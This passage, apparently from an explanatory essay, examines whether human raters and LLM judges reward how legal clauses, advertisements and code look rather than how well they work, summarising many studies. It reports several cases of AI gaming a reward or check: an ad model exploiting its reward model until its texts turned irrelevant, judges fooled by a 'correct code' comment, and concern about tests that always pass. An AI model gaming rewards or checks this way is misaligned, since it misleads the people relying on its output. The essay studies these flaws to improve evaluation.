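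Together, the experiments suggest that lay raters are more likely than lawyers to reward legalese. Lawyers have read enough of it to know its drawbacks, whereas laypeople may take it as a sign that a document is properly legal. The preference for ChatGPT's harder advice fits this account. But many people who would use "whosoever" when writing a law would prefer not to read it in their own lease. Showing laypeople the two versions of a contract and asking which is better would test their preference directly. If they chose the legalese, training a model on their votes would teach it to write contracts that people remember less well.

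### Scoring the worst defect

A rater who prefers plain English could still reward a clause that is clear but legally useless. The Polish exam guards against this with its rule that good style can't make up for a cardinal error, but the instructions to GPT-4o did not include that rule. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) apply a similar principle to contract clauses written by language models.

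They score each clause on nine dimensions, including legal soundness, completeness, allocation of risk and formal drafting quality. A score of 1 means the clause is ready to use, and a score of 5 means it is likely to end in litigation or be void. The clause's overall risk is its worst score:

R = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₉)

Suppose a clause limits a company's liability to the fees the customer has paid, but has no exception for fraud. If it scores 4 for allocation of risk and 1 for everything else, its average is 1.33, which looks excellent. Under this rule, its overall risk is still 4, because polish can't compensate for the missing exception.

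Narayanan and Singh gave four small, inexpensive models 2,244 drafting prompts each. The prompts covered 22 kinds of clause and 34 ways a clause can fail, in contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. About 24 per cent of the clauses were ready to use, 17 per cent were generally safe, 36 per cent were ambiguous or risky, and 23 per cent were seriously defective or possibly unenforceable. Only seven clauses received a score of 5.

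| Model | Ready to use (level 1) | High risk (levels 4 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% |

Consumer contracts were the most dangerous, with 27 per cent of clauses at level 4. Their typical faults included broad disclaimers and weak remedies for the customer. One clause from Qwen, "disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties", sounds like a contract but names no governing law, court or procedure.

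The researchers conclude that the models imitate the style of contracts better than they produce sound ones. The scores only partly support this. Formal drafting quality was among the strongest dimensions, and compliance and allocation of risk were among the weakest, but expressiveness, which covers clarity, precision and readability, was also among the weakest. The researchers repeatedly call Gemini fluent, yet expressiveness was one of its worst scores. Their description may be fair, since a fluent sentence can be ambiguous, but none of the nine scores measures fluency alone. The researchers also didn't ask anyone which clauses they preferred, so the study can't show that raters would be misled by polished ones.

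LLM judges supplied the scores, which is a weakness given the Polish exam results. Three models scored each clause and then ranked one another's assessments anonymously, and the top-ranked assessment became the result. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also one of the models tested, but it finished last, so it did not obviously favour itself. People reviewed about 10 per cent of the clauses, but the study doesn't report how often they agreed with the judges. It also didn't tie the clauses to one legal system, although whether a clause is enforceable often depends on which country's law applies.

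Taking the worst of nine scores means that one mistaken score is enough to flag a clause. If the judges wrongly gave a 4 on each dimension 3 per cent of the time, and these errors were independent, they would flag about 24 per cent of good clauses, which is roughly the share of clauses that actually reached level 4. Real errors probably occur together, which would lower the figure, and judges who miss defects would leave some bad clauses unflagged. The rule stops good style from hiding a legal defect only if the judge can recognise the defect.

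## Can people tell by reading an advertisement whether it will work?

A rater choosing between the bookshop's two drafts has to predict how passers-by will behave, because the text doesn't show whether an advertisement will work. By contrast, a lawyer can find a missing exception by reading a contract clause closely, because the fault is in the text.

Public health researchers have studied this question closely because they often have to choose between messages before a campaign starts. They distinguish a message's perceived effectiveness (how persuasive its audience judges it to be) from its actual effectiveness (how much it changes attitudes, intentions or behaviour). Campaign planners widely use perceived effectiveness to choose messages, but *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* notes a continuing debate about how well it predicts actual effectiveness.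 Preference data measure perceived effectiveness at best, because a rater may pick the advertisement they enjoyed more.

### Enthusiastic people or effective messages?

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude to what it recommended. They corrected this figure for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. They concluded that people's judgments of effectiveness are useful for choosing messages.

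Persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe objected that this is a correlation across people. It shows that people who rate a message highly tend to have more favourable attitudes, but a planner needs to know whether highly rated messages have larger effects. Suppose three smokers see anti-smoking advertisement A and three similar smokers see B. Each smoker rates the advertisement out of 10 and later says, also out of 10, how strongly they intend to quit.

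| Advertisement | Ratings by the three smokers | The same smokers' intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 6, 3 (average 6) | 8, 5, 2 (average 5) |
| B | 8, 5, 2 (average 5) | 9, 6, 3 (average 6) |

Across the six smokers, ratings and intentions have a correlation of 0.92. But a planner who ran the better-rated advertisement would choose A, even though B produced stronger intentions.

Smokers' ratings of anti-smoking advertisements could easily correlate with quitting even if the advertisements changed nobody's mind. Smokers who already plan to quit probably approve of most such advertisements, and they are also more likely to quit. In several studies, smokers who rated the advertisements highly were more likely to have tried to quit before.

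In 2018 O'Keefe found that the message people judged more persuasive was actually more persuasive in 58 per cent of 151 comparisons. He reported that this was not significantly different from chance, although it is close to the borderline. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05.

O'Keefe's objection applies fully to preference data. A rater who loves bookshops will like both drafts, so that enthusiasm won't affect which one they choose. The choice can help a developer only if the rater can rank messages by how well they will work, and a correlation across people is no evidence of that.

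The best recent evidence that ratings can identify effective advertisements comes from a randomised trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. They showed 1,514 American adolescents either vaping-prevention advertisements from a campaign called The Real Cost or control videos, at three visits over three weeks. The campaign's advertisements got higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit, and the adolescents who saw them were less susceptible to vaping by the end. But telling a professional campaign from control videos is much easier than choosing between two competent advertisements, which is what developers usually ask raters to do.

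The trial also suggests that the wording of the question matters. Ma and colleagues asked adolescents whether an advertisement might change behaviour (effects perceptions) and whether it was likely to get people to attend to it and think about it (message perceptions). They estimated that effects perceptions accounted for all of the advertisements' effect, and message perceptions for only a small part. The ratings were not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, "Would this make you come in today?" is probably a better question for the bookshop than "Which is the better advertisement?", because the second gets the rater thinking about advertisements instead of books.

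Ratings did worse when the messages were closer in effectiveness. In pretests for *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated several short messages about COVID-19 as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then showed four messages to separate groups of people. All four strengthened intentions to follow public health guidelines compared with seeing no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. One seemed to beat it at first, but did not when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later.

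### Do professionals choose better?

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether political professionals could predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, including legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. Campaigners had already used all the messages, for instance in voter guides and on politicians' social media accounts, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). To measure the messages' effects, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or none, then asked for their opinions. They also asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict the effects.

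Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance at predicting how well the messages would work. Laypeople overestimated the effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the laypeople's. Long experience and expertise on the issue didn't help either, even though 91 per cent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

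The task was hard. Someone had already judged each message good enough to use, so the worst ideas were probably missing. The survey also collected fewer than 400 answers per message, so the measured effects were imprecise, and even a perfect forecaster would have seemed to get some wrong. But a large advantage for the practitioners should still have shown up in nearly 23,000 predictions.

People can be experts in a genre without knowing what works. Campaign practitioners know how a message should sound and could probably spot an amateur's attempt at once. But they may seldom learn what effect each message had, because a campaign sends out hundreds before it wins or loses. Replacing lay raters with experts may therefore help less with advertisements than with legal memos.

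There is some evidence that people can predict which messages will work. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages about masks on Republicans and Democrats. The forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but all the groups overestimated the effects. Some of the experts' advantage may have come from expecting smaller effects, as it did for the political practitioners, rather than from knowing which message was better.

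Results for commercial advertising are similar. People with some expertise in advertising judged 96 matched pairs of print advertisements and picked the more effective one 55 per cent of the time. Seventeen novices scored the same advertisements on how well they followed a list of persuasion principles, and the advertisement with the higher combined score was the more effective one in 75 per cent of pairs. Advertisements can evidently contain clues to their success that people miss when they rely on an overall impression.

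Professionals can also agree with one another and still be wrong. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, gave 15 practitioners 50 pairs of web pages that companies had tested by randomly showing real visitors one version or the other. All 15 had spent at least two years running such tests. They identified the winner 48.5 per cent of the time, and 49.3 per cent of the time when they were confident. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. Yet two practitioners typically agreed with a kappa of 0.53, higher than the experts' agreement in the fiction studies.

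Dooskin estimated how much independent judgment the group contained, using the standard formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ measures how alike their answers to the same question are. With 15 judges and a ρ of 0.54, the result is about 1.8, so the 15 practitioners together supplied less independent evidence than two people who had reached their opinions separately. Adding a sixteenth would hardly help.

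Language models showed the same pattern. Two models that judged the web pages agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.74) much more than with the real results (about 0.2). Dooskin attributes this to folk wisdom about design that practitioners and models have both absorbed. In one case, all of a model's votes went to an interactive sign-up process, but the plain sign-up page won.

This looks like genre-conformity bias on web pages, but Dooskin did not vary the design conventions to see whether they caused the errors. The study also comes from Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions, though its main finding does not favor the product. Squoosh hopes to rely only on the cases where its model is most confident. That worked moderately well on the original data, but in a small later test of 33 unanimous verdicts, the model did slightly worse than chance.

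### Ratings and clicks for AI advertisements

Some research on AI advertisements measures only perceived effectiveness. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) has "Persuasion Superiority" in its subtitle, but its participants only said whether they preferred an advertisement by a person or one by AI. In *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026), AI agents score advertisements inside chatbots' answers for how likely a reader is to click. When the agents scored two advertisements very differently, most people preferred the higher-scoring one in 96 per cent of cases. Nobody has click records for such advertisements yet, so the researchers couldn't check whether the agents and the people were right.

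*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) compared people's ratings of advertisements with the clicks the advertisements received, and found that those rated higher tended to do better. In the study, 1,258 people worked with AI agents to create 7,266 advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Another 1,168 people, recruited online, rated the advertisements on a seven-point scale for text quality, image quality and how likely they were to click. Ju and Aral then ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X in early 2025. Text rated one standard deviation higher predicted a 7.0 per cent higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. Images rated one standard deviation higher predicted a 3.9 per cent lower cost per click.

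This is the comparison between messages that O'Keefe asked for, and it shows that laypeople's ratings contain some information about results. But the raters had an easier job than someone comparing two polished drafts. The teams had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could, so some of the advertisements were probably poor, and Ju and Aral deliberately sampled from low-rated to high-rated ones. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and it is easy to tell that an advertisement with missing text is unlikely to do well. X's software also determined who saw each advertisement, so the audiences may have differed.

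Even with a real relationship of this size, choosing between two advertisements by their ratings can be little better than choosing at random. Suppose click-through rates vary across advertisements with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the average. If a rating one standard deviation higher goes with a click-through rate 7 per cent higher, the correlation between the two is 7/30, or about 0.23. With bell-shaped distributions, the better-rated of two advertisements would then get the higher click-through rate between 57 and 58 per cent of the time, close to O'Keefe's count. The 30 per cent is an assumption, and a smaller spread would give a higher correlation.

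### Training on clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained on readers' clicks instead of raters' choices. An advertiser types in a text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. The paper's example is for a bookshop: "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today."

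People wrote the texts in the training data. Before Meta offered AI suggestions, many advertisers were already writing several texts for the same advertisement, and Facebook recorded how each one performed. Jiang and colleagues collected about 7 million pairs of advertisements that had the same image, title and target audience and differed only in their main text. Each text had at least 2,000 views. In each pair, they labeled the text with the higher click-through rate "chosen" and the other "rejected".

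They then fitted a reward model with the same Bradley-Terry formula that developers use for raters' choices. They also tried training a model to predict each text's click-through rate separately, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. The final reward model picked the text with the higher click-through rate in about 57 per cent of the pairs that were not in its training data.

That sounds only slightly better than O'Keefe's 58 per cent, but the click records are noisy. At a click-through rate of 3 per cent, 2,000 views produce about 60 clicks. A text whose true rate is 6.7 per cent higher should get about 64, but chance typically changes the difference between two such counts by about 11 clicks. The better text would therefore have the higher recorded rate only about 64 per cent of the time, and even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong the rest of the time. Pairs with more views would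 be more reliable.

The records may also be biased, because Facebook's tool tested the texts and favoured the ones that seemed to do best, rather than dividing readers at random. Two texts with the same target audience may therefore have reached different people within that audience.

In the last step, Jiang and colleagues adjusted a language model to write texts that the reward model scored highly. They started from a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which Meta had already trained to imitate curated advertisements. For an original text x and a variation y, training maximised the average of

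r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

Here r is the reward model's score and KL is the penalty for moving away from a reference model, as in the earlier derivation. The length term subtracts α for every token, because the model tended to write overly long texts without it.

The penalties did not fully stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward. As training continued, the scores kept rising but the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. To choose which version of the model to keep, the researchers used a second reward model trained on different data, along with a small set of human preference labels. People can recognise text that has stopped making sense, even though they may be poor at predicting clicks.

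Meta tested AdLlama from February to April 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. Half received suggestions from AdLlama and half from a model that had only learned to imitate curated advertisements. Over ten weeks, advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 per cent higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3 per cent compared with 3.1 per cent. The standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 0.7 to 13 per cent for the relative gain, so the gain is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 6.7 per cent.

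A reward model with 57 per cent accuracy was useful because training averages over millions of pairs, so random errors largely cancel out. Human ratings that are right 58 per cent of the time could be useful for the same reason, but only if the raters' mistakes are random and don't come from a shared taste for slogans.

Some of the gain may have come from the number of variations rather than from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8. Facebook tends to show the versions that do best, so having more to choose from could by itself raise the click-through rate. The extra variations do suggest that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions, so in this case the texts that drew more clicks also seem to have appealed to advertisers.

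The test compared learning from clicks with imitation, but Meta did not train a third model on raters' preferences. The imitation model had learned from existing advertisements rewritten by a language model or by contractors who followed instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question", which are close to instructions to add genre markers. The result is therefore some evidence that copying the conventions of advertising leaves room for improvement, but it can't show whether training on clicks works better than training on raters' preferences.

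Clicks are also only a stand-in for sales. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to use purchases, but found them too rare to be a reliable signal. A teasing line may attract clicks from people who never buy, and a model trained on clicks would learn to write more such lines. The underlying model was small even for 2024, and a current model might already write better advertisements, so that training on clicks would improve them less.

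INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to the missing comparison. Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura made Instagram advertisements for a company that offers outdoor activities. AI images selected for predicted performance and fit with the brand averaged a click-through rate of 0.98 per cent. AI images optimised only for their looks averaged 0.78 per cent, and a professional designer's images averaged 0.65 per cent.

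Images optimised for results got about a quarter more clicks than images optimised for looks. But the images chosen for their looks still did better than the designer's, so beauty and effectiveness were hardly opposed. Click-through rates varied widely within each group, and the comparison covers only one company and one designer. *AI in disguise* warns that advertisements vary so much that the choice of examples can determine the result of such a comparison. In a follow-up 18 months later, the AI images had only a small lead over the company's new human-designed campaign, 3.38 to 3.24 per cent.

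### What a click test costs

A developer could avoid the raters' guesses by testing every pair of advertisements on real readers. The number of views needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two click-through rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

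Suppose the first version has a click-through rate of 2 per cent and the second has a rate 6.7 per cent higher, the size of AdLlama's gain. Then p₂ is 2.134 per cent, and n is a little over 175,000 views per version. If a thousand views cost $10, comparing the two versions would cost about $3,500, whereas a rater might compare them in a minute.

Testing for sales is harder still. If one click in 50 leads to a purchase, and the second version brings 6.7 per cent more purchases, the test needs about nine million views per version. Large differences take far fewer views to detect. If the offer of £1 paperbacks doubled the bookshop's click-through rate from 2 to 4 per cent, about 1,100 views of each draft would be enough. A test needs the most views when the drafts perform almost equally, which is also when the owner loses least by choosing the wrong one.

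A developer can train a model without knowing for certain which text in every pair works better. Meta's pairs could have as few as 2,000 views per text, far too few to detect a small difference reliably, but Meta had 7 million pairs, and advertisers had already paid for the views. Few developers have records like these. A company without an advertising platform would have to buy the views or persuade a platform to share its data.

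A cheaper test could measure attitudes or intentions instead of behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared results from 317 studies and found that messages' relative effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour were very similar. Researchers could therefore show each person one of two advertisements at random and ask what they intend to do. Unlike asking people which advertisement is more persuasive, this doesn't require them to predict anyone else's reaction. But it still takes many participants to detect a small difference.

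Language models could in principle replace the participants. Persson (2026) tried this in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, using records of headline tests by the website Upworthy. The models' unadjusted answers recovered only 39 per cent of the effect that the headlines had on people. Calibrating the answers against people's responses closed the gap, but that requires testing some headlines on real readers first.

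## Do comments and tidy naming earn credit that code does not deserve?

Code is one of the easiest kinds of text in which to catch a rater who rewards how something looks rather than how well it works, because a programmer can test a program in seconds, while comparing two advertisements can take many thousands of readers. Comments are an exception because the computer ignores them, so a useless comment doesn't make any test fail.

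Suppose the bookshop counts its stock with a program that reads a supplier's file:

```python
def copies_in_stock(rows):
    # Remove the last row.
    # The supplier's file ends with a grand total, which would double the count.
    rows = rows[:-1]
    return sum(row.copies for row in rows)
```

The comment "Remove the last row" only restates the line of code below it. The comment about the grand total explains why the line is there. Without that explanation, someone maintaining the code might think the line is a mistake, delete it and double the recorded stock. They would also know from the comment to remove the line if the supplier stops sending totals.

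A rater could give code undeserved credit by thinking it more likely to work because it has comments, or by valuing a comment that restates the code as highly as one that explains it.

### Faulty programs with reassuring comments

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* tests whether superficial changes can make faulty code look right. For each of five programming languages, the researchers took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests, with one correct and one faulty human-written solution to each problem. They removed all existing comments, made one of six changes that didn't affect the program's behaviour, and then asked LLM judges whether each program was correct.

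The table shows how often two of the judges accepted the Python programs. In each cell, the first figure is for correct programs and the second for faulty ones.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7%, 36.9% | 64.2%, 19.3% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2%, 49.0% | 82.8%, 34.7% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6%, 39.2% | 63.2%, 18.7% |
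| Variables renamed with 24 random letters | 87.3%, 44.6% | 73.0%, 31.0% |
| An unused function added | 77.7%, 32.8% | 60.7%, 19.8% |
| Comment implying a novice author | 79.6%, 29.0% | 53.2%, 13.2% |
| Comments misdescribing what the code does | 60.5%, 17.5% | 48.7%, 14.5% |

The label "correct code" made the judges more likely to accept both correct and faulty programs. GPT-4o accepted correct programs 48 percentage points more often than faulty ones when neither had the label, and 43 points more often when both did. The gap shrank further when only the faulty program had the label, to 36 points for GPT-4o. For Llama 3.1 70B, another judge, it fell from 33 points to 7. A developer who trained a model on such verdicts would be teaching it to label its own code correct.

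This is a bias towards a surface feature that is hardly typical of the genre, since good programs don't usually contain a comment reading "correct code". The comment implying an expert author sounds more natural, but it had little effect on these two judges.

Replacing a variable name such as `total_sum` with random letters makes code harder for people to read, yet it usually led the judges to rate the code more favourably. In a further test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, random one-letter names lowered acceptance, but random names of two or more letters raised it above its level with the original names, and longer names raised it further. The researchers suggest that the judge may associate long names with sophistication, but this seems unlikely to explain the effect of two-letter names. Another possibility is that meaningless names hide a program's faults, and that the judge accepts a program when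 it finds none. This would explain why acceptance rose more for faulty programs than for correct ones, but not why one-letter names lowered it.

These judges gave programs more credit when their tidy naming was removed. This is not a strong test, though, because contest programmers often use terse names, so some of the originals may not have been tidy.

Length may account for some of the other effects. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across the judges and languages, but adding eight made the Python programs almost six times as long and raised Gemini's acceptance of faulty ones from 36.5 to 53.4 per cent. Asking Gemini to write test cases before deciding cut the average shift on faulty programs from 8.4 points to 4.1, but it also lowered accuracy on the unaltered programs from 71.6 to 66.8 per cent.

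LLM judges of code are also sensitive to things outside the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added cues to the judge's instructions without changing the programs. The cues raised accuracy when they pointed to the better program and lowered it when they pointed to the worse one. Distracting text reduced a GPT judge's accuracy at choosing between sets of software tests from 77.5 to 62.5 per cent. Some of the apparent preference for certain comments may therefore be a general tendency to follow hints. Judges can also be too strict about form. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that they sometimes rejected correct programs over complaints unrelated to correctness.

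### What programmers prefer

The judges in both experiments were all language models, not people, and those in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* date from 2024 or early 2025. People would probably be suspicious of a variable called `zhVMfD`. Wen and colleagues' study of students doesn't show how people respond to tidiness, because the faulty programs that convinced the students were not tidier.

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared developers' choices in real work with those of 13 automated judges. They used about 500 pairs of outputs each from automatic code completion, requested edits and chat. A language model scored the pairs on features such as clarity and error handling, and a regression estimated how much each feature influenced the developers and the judges.

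In chat, the judges gave more credit than developers did for explaining the code, and developers preferred shorter explanations. In completions and edits, the judges gave less credit than developers did for explicit, clear code. For one task involving stock prices, the developer chose a version that spelled out the starting case, while five of eight judges chose a more minimal one. The developers seem to have valued clarity in the code they would keep more than explanation in the chat window, which suggests they cared about function. But these are still preferences, and Mittal and colleagues did not measure whether the clearer code was easier to maintain. A language model also assigned the clarity scores.

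Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared preferences with results in *The RealHumanEval*. They gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, some with a model that suggested code as they typed, and some with a model that answered questions in chat. A task counted as complete when the program passed hidden tests. Programmers without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

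| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Typing suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Programmers liked the larger CodeLlama model least, although those who had it worked faster than those with the smaller one. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences did not track productivity. That is rather strong, since GPT-3.5 came first on every measure and the conclusion depends largely on one model ranking differently on preference and productivity. Each group had only about 25 to 35 people, and the difference in accepted suggestions between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. But in chat, programmers with the larger CodeLlama were 23 per cent faster than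 those with the smaller one (95 per cent interval 3 to 39 per cent), so the smaller model's better ratings were probably misleading.

The dislike had little to do with comments or naming. Programmers complained that the larger model's autocomplete suggestions ignored the rest of their code, and its chat replies took about twice as long to arrive. Whether they kept a suggestion was a better guide than whether they accepted it, because accepted suggestions from the larger CodeLlama and GPT-3.5 stayed in the code more often than those from the smaller model.

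### Does the comment help the next programmer?

Hidden tests measure whether code works, not whether its comments help someone change it later. In a newer experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured understanding directly. They asked 54 computing students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code and added features to it with only the chatbot to help.

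Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They were not much better at adding features, despite starting from better code. They recognised that they understood less and still preferred the agent, much like the people who chose less helpful plans in the earlier study. That preference was sensible for a student who only wanted a working game, but perhaps not for one who would have to maintain it.

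Among the students with the agent, those whose JavaScript contained a larger share of comments understood their code less well. Balepur and colleagues suggest that comments may be distracting. But this was an exploratory analysis of 27 people, and students with heavily commented files may have left more of the work to the agent. The questions are also a poor test of comments, because comments are most useful beside the code they explain and the students saw only selected snippets of their code while answering. When the students later had to extend their programs, some said comments made this easier. One said comments showed where to add features but did not make up for having failed to review the code properly.

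Extending someone else's code is a more realistic test of maintenance. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers working without AI extended Java programs that others had written with or without it. Their median time was 37 minutes shorter on the AI-assisted programs, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 90 minutes shorter to 38 minutes longer. The study found no sign that AI assistance made code harder to maintain, though the interval is too wide to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

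Neither experiment varied only the comments, and neither checked whether the comments raters considered good helped anyone. A direct test would give maintainers the bookshop's function to tidy up, with no comments, with the restatement or with the explanation. Researchers could count how many maintainers deleted the line that removes the total with each version, then check whether raters had preferred the version that prevented this mistake.

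Round-trip checking is a cheaper, automatic way to evaluate a description of code. One model describes a program. A second model, or the same model in a fresh session, writes a new program from the description alone. The original program's tests then run on the new one. If it passes, the description contained enough information to reproduce the behaviour that the tests cover. Because this checks an outcome, it catches descriptions that sound authoritative but leave out a necessary step.

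The check does not test whether a comment gives a maintainer information that isn't in the code. The comment "Ignore the last row and add up the copies in the others" would earn full marks, because a competent model could rebuild the bookshop's function perfectly from it. It doesn't mention the supplier's grand total, and a model trained on this check would have no reason to include that. The safest way to pass is to restate every line, which is the kind of comment a maintainer least needs. The check also mostly misses the reasons behind a design, including alternatives the author tried and rejected.

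The second model may also compensate for a wrong description by inferring the intended behavior, or write a bad program from an accurate description. Round-trip checking is therefore better suited to documentation of what a function does than to comments explaining why.

### Would the maintainer accept the change?

Passing tests isn't a program's whole job either. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark uses automated tests to judge whether models have fixed reported problems in open-source software. METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without knowing who or what had written them, and say whether they would merge each one into the project's main code.

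The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. Allowing for this inconsistency, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes did not solve the reported problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. Maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. These rejections are harder to interpret, because a maintainer who insists on the project's usual style may be keeping the code easy to read, or may be marking down working code for not looking like the project's code, which would be a form of genre-conformity bias. METR's categories don't distinguish between these motives.

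The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, although they knew the projects and what maintaining them involves.

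Tests can also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI points out in an analysis of coding benchmarks, programmers often write tests to validate one particular change. METR checked 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected valid changes in only one of them.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by the coding company Cognition to turn open-source maintainers' standards into a benchmark. The maintainers set tasks and listed what a change would need before they would merge it. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Other changes receive a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as readability.

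One task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, to handle every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user would see the same text as with the maintainers' preferred version, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line of those warnings would move. The benchmark failed Claude's version. The defect is functional, even though it does no harm until the program changes.

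Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43 per cent more essential requirements and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug that also exists in a related part of the program, the model should find and fix it there too. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8 per cent. These are average scores, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge.

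Maintainers write the requirements but don't review each model's work. Many requirements are checked by running tests, but a language model judges others, such as readability and whether code follows the project's conventions, so the weaknesses of LLM judges could return there. To reduce the risk, the people who set the tasks try to get deliberately bad solutions to pass, and check that unusual but valid ones don't fail. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, also found reasons to depart from the merged code, and in 80 per cent of the tasks in version 2.0 the reference solution differs from the change the maintainers originally accepted. Together with METR's 68 per cent, this suggests that a maintainer's approval is a better standard than passing tests, but still fallible.

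Models often have to write tests along with their code, and a test that always passes looks much like a useful one. FrontierCode has an especially good check for this. It runs the model's tests on the original, faulty program, where they should fail. Its list of methods has no equivalent for comments. A comment such as "Remove the last row" can't fail on a faulty program, so a human or AI reader has to judge whether it deserves any credit.

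## Do rubrics turn attention from form to function?

A judge scoring a code comment would do better with instructions on what to look for. A rubric lists these instructions as weighted criteria, such as "explains why the line is there, 5 points". An LLM judge decides which criteria a text meets, and the points become the training reward.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common version of the formula. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for a merit and negative for a fault. The judge sets g to 1 if the text has that merit or fault and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

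R = [sum of w·g over merits + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over faults] / sum of all |w|

A text therefore earns points for each merit it has and each fault it avoids, and R is the weighted share of criteria met.

Developers had good reasons to expect rubrics to help. Anyone can read a rubric and change it, whereas a preference record doesn't include the rater's reasons. A judge who must answer several specific questions is also less able to rely on whether the text looks right. In the toy formula a·m + b·f, a developer could in principle set *a* to zero by leaving genre markers out of the rubric. *JudgmentBench* cites early research in which models trained on rubrics followed instructions better than models trained on preferences.

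### A rubric for the bookshop

Suppose a developer scores bookshop advertisements on four criteria. One candidate is the owner's plain notice: "All second-hand paperbacks £1 until six tonight. The plumber needs the back room tomorrow." The other reads "Amazing deals on second-hand paperbacks! Hurry in today! A world of stories awaits! Your next great adventure starts HERE!"

| Criterion | Points available | Slogans | Plain notice |
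|---|---|---|---|
| Names the offer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Contains a call to action | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Has a lively tone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives this reader a reason to come now | 2 | 0 | 2 |
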